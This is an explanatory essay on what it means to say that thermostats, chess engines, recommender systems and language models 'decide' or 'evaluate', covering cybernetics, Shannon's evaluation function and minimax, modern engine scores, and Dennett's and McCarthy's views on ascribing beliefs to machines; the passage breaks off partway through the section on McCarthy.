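# Saying that machines decide and evaluate: thermostats, chess engines, recommender systems and language models

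## What it means to say that a machine decides or evaluates

People describe machines with verbs they first learned to use for one another. They say that a thermostat decides to switch on the heating, that a chess program evaluates a position, and that a recommender system (software that scores items for a user and shows the highest-ranked ones) decides what appears in a feed. Engineers, manufacturers and customers all talk this way, and they rarely mean that the machine is conscious. The habit matters more now that people use the same verbs for language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as assistants. Some people think the older usage justifies the newer one, while others use the comparison with thermostats to argue that language models do very little. Both arguments depend on what the verbs mean when people use them for simple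 machines.

### Some specimens

The maker of an electric blanket told customers to put its control, a small box that senses the temperature of the room, near the bed. On a radiator, the maker warned, the control would "think" the whole room was hot and turn the blanket down. Beside a draughty window, it would "think" the whole room was cold and make the bed too hot. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, quoted the passage in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a draft of an article for the magazine *Psychology Today*. He expected philosophers, psychologists and English teachers to accuse the manufacturer of anthropomorphism, and he took the manufacturer's side, writing that "they could even have left off the quotes". He conceded that most people can understand a thermostat without the word "think", and only guessed that the word would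 help some of them.

Companies still write like this, mostly without the quotation marks. Google's help page *Learn about when your thermostat’s display turns on* has a sentence that begins "How your Nest thermostat decides when to turn on the screen". HomeServe is a home-repair company, and its blog post *When Your Thermostat Thinks It's Smarter Than You* describes a smart thermostat that sometimes "decides no one is home" because the owner is watching television in the basement and has left their phone in the kitchen.

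Chess players also describe engines this way. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, tell users that it supplies evaluations and "what it considers the best move". An explainer on the chess site Lichess says that a score of +3 means "it thinks that White is ahead by three pawns". Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, describes a system that "automatically determines which content shows up in your feed" and "considers" signals about each post. Journalists go a little further. My9NJ's *Instagram explains how it ranks the content you see* has a heading on how Instagram "decides" and refers to accounts "the app thinks the user will enjoy".

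### Three senses of "decide" and two of "evaluate"

These writers are not all reporting the same kind of fact. "Decide" has at least three senses that matter here, and "evaluate" has two.

| Sense | What the speaker reports | Said of a machine | Said of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide (selection) | It produced one of several possible outputs, in a way that depended on the input | "The thermostat decided to turn on the heat." | "The goalkeeper decided to dive left before she had time to think." |
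| Decide (deliberation) | It settled a question by weighing reasons | "The program weighed the case for each treatment and decided on surgery." | "After a week of lists and phone calls, Amal decided to sell the house." |
| Decide (authority) | It settled a matter with binding effect for others | "The benefits system decided that the claimant gets nothing." | "The judge decided the case in the tenant's favour." |
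| Evaluate (scoring) | It assigned a number or rank by a rule | "The engine evaluated the position at +1.5." | "The clerk evaluated two hundred answer sheets against the key." |
| Evaluate (judging) | It held something to be good or bad | "The chatbot evaluated the plan and held it to be cruel." | "The critic evaluated the novel and found it dishonest." |

Everyone understands all five sentences about machines, but not everyone would accept them all as true. The thermostat and the chess engine are easy cases, but people disagree about whether any program has ever weighed a reason or held anything to be cruel.

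One event can fit more than one sense of "decide". A judge normally weighs reasons and also binds the parties, but a judge who secretly tossed a coin would still have decided the case in the authority sense, without deliberating. The selection sense is broad enough to include a coin-sorting machine and, if a stone's starting position counts as an input, perhaps a stone that can roll down either side of a ridge. Nobody says the stone decided, so speakers evidently require more than selection before they say that something decided, such as that somebody built it to respond to its surroundings.

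The scoring sense can be exact, as it is in chess. A chess program has an evaluation function, the rule by which it gives a position a number. Stockfish's developers used to express this number in pawns, so that a score of 1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Now a score of 1.0 means a 50 percent chance of winning, and a score of 0.0 means that a win and a loss are equally likely and a draw is almost certain. The developers fitted this scale to games that the program played against itself at a fixed time limit, and they caution that against a weak opponent even a position with a negative score may end in a win. A score on this scale is a forecast about games between equally strong players, and its accuracy does not depend on whether anyone cares who wins.

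People still describe scoring as judging. Lichess's explainer calls the evaluation function a means of "numerically judging" a position. Chess websites use Stockfish's output to label moves with terms such as "blunder", which Stockfish itself does not do, so a player who sees that word is reading a criticism based on a scoring rule. Meta writes that posts appear higher when the system predicts they will provide more "value" to the user, and the predictions it lists are mostly about behaviour, such as whether the user will comment, scroll on, or turn on the sound. Its prediction of how informative a post is seems harder to classify, because it uses a signal that a language model generates to "assess the post's content quality". That signal may be another score, or it may be closer to a reader's judgement.

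### Ascription, intentionality and consciousness

To ascribe a state or an act to something is to say that it has that state or does that act. Someone who says an electric blanket's control "thinks" the room is cold ascribes a thought to the control. Saying so changes nothing inside the control. The control may have that thought, the speaker may be wrong, or the speaker may be using "thinks" as a convenient way to say something else.

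Intentionality, in the philosopher's sense, is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather, and has no special connection with intending to do things. The thought that the manufacturer ascribed to the control is about the room, and it is false because the air on the window sill is cold but the room is not. HomeServe's thermostat makes the same kind of mistake when it detects no movement and no phone and wrongly "decides" that the house is empty. Both devices are working properly when they make these mistakes. An engineer could explain the mistakes by describing where the sensor sits and what the circuit does next, but a customer will understand them faster if the explanation uses a verb that allows for being wrong about something.

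A thing is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. For example, a person lying in an overheated bed feels hot, while the blanket presumably has no experience.

It seems that a thing can be about something without experiencing anything. A printed airline guide, for example, is about flights and feels nothing. McCarthy (1983), in *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, observed that people say the schedule is in the guide but do not say that the guide knows it. Being about something is evidently not enough for people to describe a thing with a mental verb. They may be more willing to use one for the blanket control because, unlike the guide, it acts on what it registers. Philosophers disagree over whether the guide is about flights only because readers interpret it that way, and over whether aboutness that does not depend on an interpreter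 requires consciousness. A speaker can say that the control "thinks" the room is cold without settling either question.

### Literal, figurative and technical use

Someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and thumps it is speaking figuratively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, people speaking figuratively generally do not mean what they say and expect their audience to notice. If asked, the person would admit that the terminal doesn't really hate anyone. Although McCarthy sympathized with the blanket maker, he called this kind of anthropomorphism "just as silly as ever".

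"Computer memory" is a different case. The engineers who first called a store of data a memory were borrowing a word for something people have, but the word has since gained a second literal meaning, for something measured and sold by the gigabyte. "This laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory" is literally true or false, and the buyer can check. An owner asked whether it really has 16 gigabytes of memory can say yes without qualification, and no one concludes that the laptop can recall past experiences. Similarly, an electrician who talks about "a bank of switches" is not making a comparison with finance.

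"Evaluate" has changed in the same way in computer chess. Stockfish's developers define the quantity, state its scale and revise it when it stops being useful. "Decide" is harder to place, but an early magazine report offers a hint. Time's *The Thinking Machine* describes the homeostat, a device of four magnets that returned to balance after a disturbance. The reporter wrote that its builder, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, said it could "think" because it quickly "chooses the proper way" back. The reporter put quotation marks around "think" but not around "chooses", and Google's writers put none around "decides". Writers therefore seem to feel less need to qualify verbs of selection than verbs of thought, although a few examples of different verbs from different decades cannot show when they stopped qualifying them, or whether they would stand by the verb if questioned.

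What a thermostat's owner claims by saying "the thermostat decided to turn on the heat" depends on how "decide" is classified. If the verb has a settled technical sense, the sentence is plainly true and implies no more about a mind than talk of a computer's "memory" does. If the verb is figurative, the sentence is strictly false and the owner means something else by it. A third position is that the verb keeps its old sense and the machine has very little of what it names. McCarthy held a similar view about belief, based on a theory he had published in 1979.

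### What a sentence implies and what it suggests

"Saying that a machine decides implies that it is conscious" can mean two things. It may mean that "the machine decides" can be true only if the machine is conscious, a relation linguists call entailment. Or it may mean that hearers tend to infer consciousness from the sentence, although the speaker can withdraw the suggestion. Such a suggestion is an example of what the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature, which is meaning one thing by saying another.

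eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Conversational implicatures* separates what a sentence entails from what it only suggests by testing whether a speaker can deny each without contradiction. "This is a book about the history of China" entails that this is a book, and it may suggest that the book is long. Adding "but it is not a book" creates a contradiction. Adding "but it is not long" does not, since the book may be a short summary. The speaker can therefore cancel the suggestion but not the entailment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "Indeed, all do."

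The same test works on the machine. A speaker can say "The thermostat decided to turn on the heat, though it feels nothing" without contradiction, but "The thermostat is in agony, though it feels nothing" is contradictory. In the selection sense of "decided", so is "The thermostat decided to turn on the heat, though it had only one possible output and ignored the temperature", because the second half denies everything the verb reported. In that sense, a speaker who says a machine "decided" is committed to its having had alternatives and to its choice having depended on an input, but not to its feeling anything. McCarthy made a similar point about animals. He argued that a person who says "The dog wants to go out" takes no position on whether the dog even knows that it wants to go out, and he thought people could talk about machines in the same way.

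The test is limited because "decide" is ambiguous, and a listener who hears "though it feels nothing" may settle on whichever sense makes the sentence coherent. The result therefore shows that one sense of the verb doesn't imply feeling, but not whether the sense that involves deliberation does. Most people are unsure what they have been asked to imagine when they hear "she weighed the reasons all night and decided to leave, though there is nothing it is like to be her."

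More fundamentally, the cancelling test cannot show what deciding requires. It shows what speakers commit themselves to by using a word, but a denial can sound coherent and still be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Tom's age is 67, but not prime." This is necessarily false, because 67 is a prime number, yet the speaker has only shown poor arithmetic. Similarly, if a philosophical argument proved that nothing can decide without being conscious, the thermostat sentence might be necessarily false even though it sounds coherent.

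It also cannot show what hearers infer, which psychologists have tested with surveys and experiments since 2007. What a sentence suggests varies with context. A thermostat's owner has no need to add "though it feels nothing", because the shared knowledge of what a thermostat is already cancels any suggestion that it feels.

### Two arguments from the same comparison

The permissive argument moves from simple machines to language models in order to license the verbs:

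1. People say that thermostats, chess engines and recommender systems decide or evaluate, and they do not thereby imply that these machines are conscious.
2. What they report is that the machine selects an output or assigns a score.
3. A language model also selects outputs or assigns scores.
4. So people may say that a language model decides or evaluates, on the same terms, without implying that it is conscious.

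The deflating argument uses the comparison to limit what anyone should believe about the model:

1. A thermostat decides only in the sense that it selects an output, and no deliberation, judging or experience goes on in it.
2. A language model decides only in the sense in which a thermostat does.
3. So no deliberation, judging or experience goes on in a language model either.

The two arguments use the same comparison for opposite purposes. Defenders of the permissive argument want people to keep using the words and leave open what else may be going on inside the model, while defenders of the deflating argument want to settle that question. Someone could consistently accept both arguments by allowing the verb but denying that it describes anything beyond selection. The permissive argument depends on its first premise, particularly on whether the shared knowledge that prevents misunderstanding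 when people talk about thermostats also prevents it when they talk about a program that writes "I decided" in fluent English. The deflating argument depends almost entirely on the word "only" in its second premise.

*Does a Thermostat Think?* (Callahan, 2012), a blog post that predates today's language models, is a good example of the deflationary attitude. Callahan remarked that few people regard a thermostat as thinking about the temperature and deciding whether to turn on the furnace. He plainly meant deliberation, and about that he is probably right, though beside Google's help page his remark looks mistaken about usage. He argued that nobody supposes a forklift that can raise four tons has deeper thoughts about lifting than one that can raise a single ton, and that it is just as confused to suppose that circuits that play good chess think while circuits that merely add do not. He considered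 whether a machine thinks to be a philosophical question, not a technological one. The analogy works if a chess program differs from an adding circuit only by doing more of the same thing, as one forklift differs from another. McCarthy denied that machines in general differ only in this way. He held that they have intellectual qualities "to differing extents", and that the qualities a particular machine has depend on how people have programmed it.

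## Thermostats and chess programs described as seeking and evaluating, from 1943

Anyone can follow what a thermostat or a simple chess program does step by step, and this settles much of what we can mean by saying that it "decides" or "evaluates". Scientists and philosophers were arguing over how to describe such machines in the 1940s, before any computer had played a full game of chess.

### How a thermostat works

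Machines that regulate their own heat are much older than electronics. *The Engineering of Purpose* opens with a passage from 1624 in which the French scholar Peiresc reports the inventor Cornelis Drebbel's claim to have made a furnace that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

A household thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule. Suppose the owner sets the target to 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading is below 19 and off when the reading is above 21. Anywhere between those limits, it leaves the heater as it was. Four readings on a cold evening would go like this:

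| Reading | Heater before | What the rule requires | Heater after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8 °C | off | below 19, so switch on | on |
| 20.3 °C | on | between the limits, so no change | on |
| 21.1 °C | on | above 21, so switch off | off |
| 20.3 °C | off | between the limits, so no change | off |

The sensor reads 20.3 twice, yet the heater is on after one of these readings and off after the other. The temperature alone doesn't fix what the thermostat does. If *r* is the reading and *h* the state of the heater, the whole rule is:

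- *h* becomes "on" if *r* < 19
- *h* becomes "off" if *r* > 21
- *h* keeps its previous value if 19 ≤ *r* ≤ 21

Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It requires one bit of memory, which the position of the switch can store. With a single limit at 20, small draughts would repeatedly turn the heater on and off, wearing out the switch.

A thermostat needs feedback as well as a rule to control a room's temperature. The heater warms the room, which changes the sensor's reading, and the reading switches the heater on or off. If someone moved the sensor to the house next door, the thermostat would follow the same rule, but the heater would no longer affect the reading, and the room could get as hot as the heater could make it.

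The target of 20 °C appears nowhere in the rule, and the switch does nothing when the temperature rises or falls through 20. Someone who says that the thermostat "wants the room at 20" is describing the owner's setting and the pattern that results from it. "It decided to leave the heating on" is true of the second reading in the selection sense, because two outputs were possible and which one occurred depended on the reading and the stored state.

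### How the 1943 paper defined purpose

The idea that machines can have goals became a scientific proposal during the Second World War. In September 1940, with Britain under air attack, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to the head of American war research to offer his help (Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener and Julian Bigelow then tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short essay that became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

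In the essay, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs, and to leave its internal structure aside. They called any change in an object relative to its surroundings "behavior". That takes in almost everything, so they narrowed it in steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers by energy that stays outside it.
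2. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.
3. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal corrects what the object does next.
4. Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its target will be. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going, while an amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it.

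"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behaviour by its goal, and calls it teleological only when feedback controls it. According to the paper, every purposeful act needs some signal from its goal at some time, but not necessarily once the act is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees to alter the movement, so the paper classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

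Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that only some machines have purposes. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. Someone can fire a gun at random. But a torpedo that homes in on its target does have a purpose, in their view, because pursuing the target is part of how it works, whoever launches it.

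"Teleology" was a disreputable word in science because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues removed that implication. The torpedo turns left because of its present error, not because of any collision that may follow. They also left out awareness, even though they traced the concept of purpose to people's awareness of their own voluntary acts. They wrote that a person who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. But their definition does not require the torpedo to be aware of anything, so saying, in their vocabulary, that it "seeks" a ship ascribes no experience to it.

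The vocabulary of purpose also helped produce a hypothesis that physiologists can test, whether or not it is right to call a machine purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too far each time it corrects itself. Each overshoot produces a larger correction in the opposite direction, until the machine swings so widely that it misses the light. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, make similar movements when they carry a glass of water to their lips. The hand swings more and more as it gets nearer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested from this similarity that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

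The essay does not mention thermostats, and the definition fits them a little awkwardly. A thermostat alone controls energy that stays outside it, as the soaring bird does, and would count as passive. Together with the boiler it is active, so its classification depends on where an observer draws the boundary of "the object". The room also never reaches a final condition, since its temperature rises and falls all winter, so the goal has to be a range of temperatures that the system returns to. If we allow that, an ordinary thermostat with its boiler is teleological and non-predictive, like the amoeba. A heating controller that starts the boiler at five so that the bedroom will be warm by seven is predictive, like the cat.

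### Taylor's objection and the reply

By 1950 Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had brought these ideas a large audience, and the philosopher Richard Taylor re-examined the essay's definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found that they covered things nobody would describe in those terms. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a motionless object, such as a lamp post, is behaving whenever something moves past it.

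Taylor had a similar complaint about the goal. The definition relies on the word "correlation", which the essay uses only once and never defines. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation between two things, which lets almost any outcome qualify as a goal. A boulder that has rolled to the foot of a hill stands in a definite spatial relation to the hill, and so does one that has stuck halfway down. He also argued that it is hard to say which state is the goal of an inanimate thing without implicitly relying on people's purposes. For example, a thermostat's operation results in both a room near 20 °C and a monthly gas bill, but we call only the room temperature its goal.

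Feedback answers part of this objection. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to its usual range. If the price of gas doubles, the thermostat does nothing to bring the bill back down. An observer could therefore discover which outcome the machine corrects for by disturbing it, without asking what the owner wants. The requirement that behaviour be active also excludes some unwanted cases, such as a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge, because the nudge supplied the energy. But these replies defend only the narrower class of teleological behaviour. The broader class of purposeful behaviour still depends on what someone "may" interpret as directed to a goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had conceded that this was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

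In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism and a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They noted that Taylor had attacked their criteria, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their original paper. They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver.

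For someone watching the chase from a window, it makes very little difference whether a driver or a heat-seeking mechanism is in control. The man on the road has to dodge either way, and he can judge when from the same facts about speed and steering. Over a longer period, the difference may be considerable. A driver might brake on recognizing the man as his brother, and might lie to the police afterwards, while the mechanism would do neither. A behavioural analysis can include these facts too, but only by examining much more than the chase, which was all the example contained.

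Taylor answered by saying, for the first time, what he thought purpose required. He explained it in terms of an agent's desires and beliefs, and he used "believes" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. He also pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat among his examples. The dispute was therefore about what must be true of a thing before it has a purpose. The cyberneticists required only a pattern of correction, while Taylor also required a desire and a belief behind it. Because he allowed for beliefs that the believer has never thought about, it is harder to say why a thermostat has none, and McCarthy later credited thermostats with three.

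### Shannon's evaluation function

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published his plan for a chess program in the same year as this exchange, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He chose chess partly because people generally think that playing it well takes "thinking", which he put in quotation marks. If a machine could do it, he wrote, we would have to either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or narrow our concept of thinking.

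He was less careful with other verbs. He wrote that the machine chooses its move, without putting "chooses" in quotation marks, and that one kind of instruction to the computer "involves a decision". In his example, the computer compares the numbers in boxes 291 and 118. If the first is larger, it goes on to the next instruction, and if not, it takes its next instruction from box 345. This decision is no more elaborate than the thermostat's comparison of a reading with 19.

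"Evaluation" originally had an exact meaning. In some games, you can work out with a simple calculation who will win if both sides play perfectly. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose. Piles of one, two and three matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Westinghouse had exhibited a machine that played Nim without error.

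Chess also has an exact evaluation, because every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Shannon wrote these values as +1, −1 and 0, but nobody can calculate them for most positions. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games from the starting position, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to make its first move.

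He therefore proposed an approximation based on the rules of thumb in chess books. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. He gave the king 200, more than everything else combined, so that no amount of material could make up for losing it. The program adds up White's pieces, subtracts Black's, and adjusts the result for less tangible things:

score = 200Δ*K* + 9Δ*Q* + 5Δ*R* + 3(Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5(Δ*D* + Δ*S* + Δ*I*) + 0.1Δ*M*

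Here Δ means White's total minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* stand for three kinds of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and *M* for a player's legal moves. Shannon allowed for further terms. If White has an extra knight, two more isolated pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +1.5.

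Unless the program has miscounted, this number is correct as a weighted count of what is on the board, but it may be badly wrong as a guide to who is winning. The rules of thumb behind it have only what Shannon called "a kind of statistical validity", and the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough guesses. Strictly, the true value of a position can only be a win, a loss or a draw, not +1.5. But Shannon thought a continuous scale was right for imperfect players, who can win easily when a queen ahead but may find it very hard when only a pawn ahead.

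### How minimax chooses a move

The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. When White takes Black's queen, the formula puts White 9 points ahead, even if Black can take White's queen on the next move. Shannon proposed having the machine work through the replies before using the score.

Suppose White can take a knight or make a quiet move. If White takes the knight and Black then makes a mistake, White is a knight ahead, and the position scores +3. But Black can instead win a rook, which makes the score 3 − 5 = −2. After the quiet move, Black's best reply leaves the score at 0.

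A program that looked only at the board after its own move would take the knight. Minimax assumes instead that the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program. It first finds the minimum for each move, and then picks the move with the largest minimum:

- taking the knight: min(+3, −2) = −2
- the quiet move: 0
- the choice: max(−2, 0) = 0, so the program plays the quiet move

To look further ahead, the program repeats the calculation backwards from the furthest positions to the present one, taking the maximum when it is White's turn and the minimum when it is Black's. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes for White of the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

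The choice depends heavily on the assumption about the opponent. If Black fails to see the winning reply with probability *p*, taking the knight is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than 40 percent. A strong player who knows that the opponent is a beginner might reasonably take the knight. Minimax makes the same assumption about every opponent, so "it expected Black to win the rook" describes that assumption rather than an opinion the program has formed about this opponent.

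Shannon knew that his basic program would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means about a billion evaluations, or more than sixteen minutes a move even at one microsecond each. Human masters are far more selective. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud, one considered sixteen lines of play and 44 positions in all. So Shannon proposed a second version that would follow checks, captures and threats much further than other moves, and would apply the formula only when no exchange was in progress. He believed this version would play fairly well, and he listed freedom from laziness among its advantages over people.

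He also noticed that the programmer could easily change the machine's style. Higher penalties for weak pawns would make it a cautious positional player, while a longer search of forced sequences would make it play more combinations. It would sacrifice its queen "brilliantly" if the reward came within the number of moves it could search, but not if the reward came one move later. The program could not learn from its mistakes. Shannon considered having a second program adjust the weights according to the results of games, but thought the methods then available were not very practical.

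### What an engine's score has meant since

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still followed Shannon's plan in outline. It searched an enormous number of positions and scored them with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of thousands of features, many of which its engineers had tuned by hand with advice from grandmasters. The score could be wrong because an important feature was missing, a feature had the wrong weight, or the search stopped just before the position changed significantly.

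AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself, given only the rules. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect play from a position would lead to one of these three results, but nobody can compute which, so AlphaZero used the results of actual games instead. A neural network learned to predict the result from the position. Its output is an estimate of the average result when AlphaZero plays on against itself, and no one programmed in that a queen is worth 9. The estimate can be wrong about kinds of position that rarely came up in training. It also does not distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning and losing, which matters to players, because both average 0.

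AlphaZero also searched, but it tried promising moves repeatedly and averaged the values of the positions they led to, instead of using minimax. In the knight example, it would increasingly try the reply that wins the rook, and the average for taking the knight would fall towards −2.

Stockfish took the neural network but kept a search closer to Shannon's. Its developers added a network to the evaluation in 2020. As the network took over from the hand-written terms, there was less and less reason to express scores in pawns, and version 15.1, released in December 2022, brought in the present scale, on which +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning. The developers removed the last hand-written terms in 2023. The curve that connects scores with chances is S-shaped, and a simplified version is:

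*W* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*s* − 1)))

Here *s* is the displayed score, *W* is the chance of winning and *k* sets how steep the curve is. When *s* is 1, the exponent is zero and *W* is one half for any *k*. The chance of losing comes from the same formula with −*s* in place of *s*, and the rest is the chance of a draw. If *k* were 5, a round number for illustration, a score of 0 would mean a win in fewer than 1 percent of games, a loss equally often, and a draw in the rest. A score of +0.50 would mean a win in about 8 percent of games, not the 25 percent expected if the chance of winning rose in a straight line with the score. People who still read the scores that way, or as fractions of a pawn, will misjudge them.

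A single game can't refute a score of +1.00, since only half of such positions should end in a win. Checking the scale requires collecting many positions with that score, playing them out under the conditions the developers used, and counting the wins. The scale might pass this test overall and still mislead about a particular type of position, such as one where the side with less material has built a fortress that the other side can't break into.

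The word "evaluation" has covered a weighted count of pieces, a prediction of average results and a calibrated chance of winning. All three score a position, but only the last two are forecasts that anyone can check against a record of games.

### Chess without explicit search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on a very large set of positions that the chess engine Stockfish had scored. Given a position and a legal move, the network predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish would assign to the move. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people without ever generating the opponent's replies.

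Such a program did not "look ahead" in the sense that Shannon's machine did, by setting up future positions and working backwards from them. Stockfish looked ahead to produce the training scores, and the network learned to reproduce them. When several moves all looked almost certain to win, the network sometimes drifted from one to another without finishing the game, because it scored each move without planning a sequence of moves.

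But a network may still do something like looking ahead without an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In some tactical positions, they could read from the network's internal activity which move it would play two turns later, and interfering with the activity on the relevant squares made its choice of the current move worse. This is good evidence that, at least in such positions, the network used information about a later move to choose the current one. It doesn't establish that the network compares many lines of play as minimax does, and the findings may not hold for the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

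It used to be safe to say that any strong chess program "looked ahead", because its programmers had written the search themselves. For a trained network, that description is a hypothesis about its internal workings, which researchers have to test. The same is true for language models that play chess from a written list of moves.

### What the engine does that the thermostat doesn't

The thermostat compares one reading with two fixed limits. It has two possible outputs, but it doesn't represent the one it didn't produce or what would have followed from it. At 21.1 °C it switches the heater off. If we explain that the room would otherwise have become too hot, we are giving the designer's reason for the rule.

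A searching engine does work out something of this kind. Before declining the knight, it sets up the position after the capture, finds the reply that wins the rook, and scores the result at −2. "It didn't take the knight because it would have lost a rook" therefore describes a calculation that the engine made and that changed its move. If a programmer changed that score to +2, the engine would take the knight. The transformer that plays without search is an intermediate case, since it scores each alternative but does not explicitly calculate what would follow.

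This matters for the deflating argument that a language model decides only as a thermostat does. Even Shannon's chess program does more than that, because it represents several courses of action and compares where they lead, though we need not suppose that it has any experience. Whether this comparison amounts to weighing reasons is less clear. Like a reason a person might have, the score of −2 counts against the capture and can be outweighed. But the engine cannot question whether losing a rook is worth avoiding, or whether it should try to win at all, because the evaluation function and the search settle both before the game begins.

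## Dennett and McCarthy on when such descriptions are justified, 1971 to 1981

A person can follow minimax when there are only two moves to compare, but not when playing a real program, which examines far more positions than a person could check during a game. To guess the program's next move, the player usually asks what a sensible opponent would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this habit, and McCarthy reached a similar theory while trying to design intelligent programs. Both concluded that even a thermostat can have beliefs, but they gave different accounts of what makes that true.

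### Three ways to predict one chess move

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer that can take your knight but will lose a rook if it does. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do.

From the physical stance, you predict what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. With a chess computer, you would trace the electrical effects of your typed move through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. You don't need to know anything about chess to predict that a flooded computer won't reply to your move.

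From the design stance, you assume that each part works as designed. If you have the program, you can predict its move by working through the minimax calculation yourself. You don't need to know what the circuits are made of, but your prediction will fail if one of them breaks.

The intentional stance also assumes that the computer is well designed, so that it will make the most rational move given its goals and information. Its goal is to win, and it has information about where the pieces stand. If it would lose a rook by taking the knight, you can predict that it will play something else, even if you know nothing about the program.

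Each of these shortcuts adds a way for a prediction to be wrong. A prediction from the intentional stance fails if the machine malfunctions, and also if it works perfectly but its programmer did a poor job. For example, a program that ignores your replies will take the knight. The prediction also depends on what information the computer has. Dennett remarked that the best move against him might depend on whether the machine had the information that he could not see four moves ahead.

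Dennett thought that chess players take the intentional stance towards a computer opponent because they have no practical alternative. By 1971, he wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could refuse to take the intentional stance towards such a program, he wrote, "and accept its checkmates". A player who does take it begins by assuming that the program is rational, and assumes less rationality after it blunders. If the player discovers that the program never looks more than three moves ahead, they can set a trap four moves deep, a strategy that relies partly on knowledge of the design. The same person might take the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the computer.

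Dennett thought it was a small step from "it has the information" to "it believes". A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English possesses its information only in a weak sense. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, because it uses that information to choose a move. But Dennett didn't claim in 1971 that the computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and he said they could call these "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. He considered adopting the stance a practical decision, neither right nor wrong in itself.

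Predicting a move in this way doesn't explain how the machine found it. Dennett compared describing part of a system as reading a signal or understanding a message to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must repay by showing how parts that understand nothing can do the work. Minimax provides that explanation for Shannon's program, because "it saw that it would lose a rook" can be restated as a list of replies and some subtraction. When a trained network declines the same knight, the prediction may be just as good, but the explanation is missing until someone discovers how the network does it.

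### McCarthy's two tests

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs, wants and other mental qualities to a machine when doing so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain what it does, or repair or improve it.

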